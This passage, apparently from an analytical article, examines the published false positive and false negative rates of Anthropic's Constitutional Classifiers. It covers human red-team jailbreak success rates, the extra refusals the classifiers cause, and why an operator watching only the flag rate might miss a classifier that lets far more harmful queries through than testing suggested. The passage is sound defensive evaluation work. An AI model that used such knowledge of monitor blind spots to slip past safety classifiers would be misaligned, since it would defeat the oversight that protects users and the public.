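An attack success rate is also not quite an FNR, because some attacks would have failed without the classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the research, gives success rates of 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them, so the classifiers let through about 5.1% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Sharma and colleagues tested an earlier prototype on a sample of what human testers had typed while trying to defeat it, and the success rate fell from about 14% to 0.5%. Much of the difference between 0.5% and 4.4% arose because most of the human testers' attempts would have failed anyway. Dividing 0.5 by 14 gives 3.6%, which is fairly close to 5.1%.

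#### Is 0.38% a refusal rate?

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that flagged 0.05% of production traffic and compares this with "a refusal rate of 0.38%" for the earlier system. But the original paper reports 0.38 percentage points as the increase over the unguarded model, which already refused some requests, so the guarded model's total refusal rate was higher than 0.38%.

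The refusal rate was probably over 1%. Anthropic's post reports that the increase was not statistically significant. An increase of 0.38 points in 5,000 conversations is 19 extra refusals, which would be significant in a standard comparison of two percentages unless the unguarded model had refused at least about 0.8% of conversations. The same comparison gives a range of zero to about 0.8 points for the true increase. If both versions processed the same 5,000 conversations, counting only those where the outcomes differed could have given a narrower range.

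*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of the successor, correctly calls the 0.38 an increase but then describes the new 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. This compares the share of traffic that the new system flags with the extra refusals that the original caused. The original classifiers may have flagged more than 0.38% of conversations, because flagging a request that Claude would have refused anyway doesn't add a refusal.

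Cunningham and colleagues' own results contain a closer comparison, because they also built a version of the older design and measured its refusals:

| System | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 method, with the prototype's broader list of weapons topics | 1.74% | false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic |
| 2025, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points | increase in refusals over the unguarded model |
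| 2026 version of the older design | 0.073% | share of production traffic refused |
| 2026 production system | 0.05% | share of production traffic flagged |

The refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%. Even that comparison is inexact, since the systems guarded different Claude models. Two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but cost more to run. The fall from 1.74% to 0.38 percentage points mostly shows how much such figures depend on what the classifier has to look for.

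The 0.05% figure comes from a month of shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifier processed real traffic without acting on its decisions. The paper defines it as the share of all queries that were flagged, although the announcement describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Under the paper's definition, some of the flags may have been correct. If one query in 10,000 was harmful and the system caught 95% of those, nearly a fifth of the flags were correct and the FPR was about 0.04%. Without labels for the flagged queries, 0.05% is in effect an upper limit on the FPR.

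An average over all traffic can also hide a much higher false positive rate for some users. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. If chemistry questions made up 1% of traffic and accounted for all the false positives, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that one chemistry question in 20 was wrongly flagged. Separate rates for each kind of benign traffic, like those for the Gemini probes, would reveal the difference.

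For detection, Cunningham and colleagues mainly report how often human testers found serious weaknesses, which was once in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. This figure can't be used as a false negative rate. It counts only attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, so a tester who got one dangerous answer would not be counted. It also divides by every query the testers submitted, including failed ones.

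#### What the split leaves assumed

The false negative rate (FNR) from synthetic cases and the false positive rate (FPR) from real data have to describe the same classifier at the same threshold. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most constructed attacks while keeping false positives below set limits on two public collections of prompts. If production traffic had caused many more false positives than those collections did, Anthropic would have had to raise the thresholds, and the measured detection rate would no longer have applied. The two rates also need the same unit, so an FPR per conversation can't be combined with an FNR per prompt.

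To use a month of shadow deployment traffic in the estimate, we have to assume that users will send similar messages once the classifier starts blocking them. But users may rephrase after a refusal, and they never see one during shadow deployment. Rephrasing could change the FPR as well as the FNR, because people with harmless questions do it too.

The largest assumption is that the classifier misses constructed harmful cases as often as real ones. The flag rate can't test this assumption if the prevalence is unknown, and it is a poor check even if the prevalence is known. Suppose a million queries include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier wrongly flags 405 benign ones. If its FNR is 5%, as in the constructed test, it flags 500 queries in total. If its FNR is actually 35%, it flags 470. Chance alone would make the total vary by about 22 between batches of a million queries. An operator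 who watched only the flag rate would therefore probably not notice that the classifier was missing seven times as many harmful queries as expected from the test.
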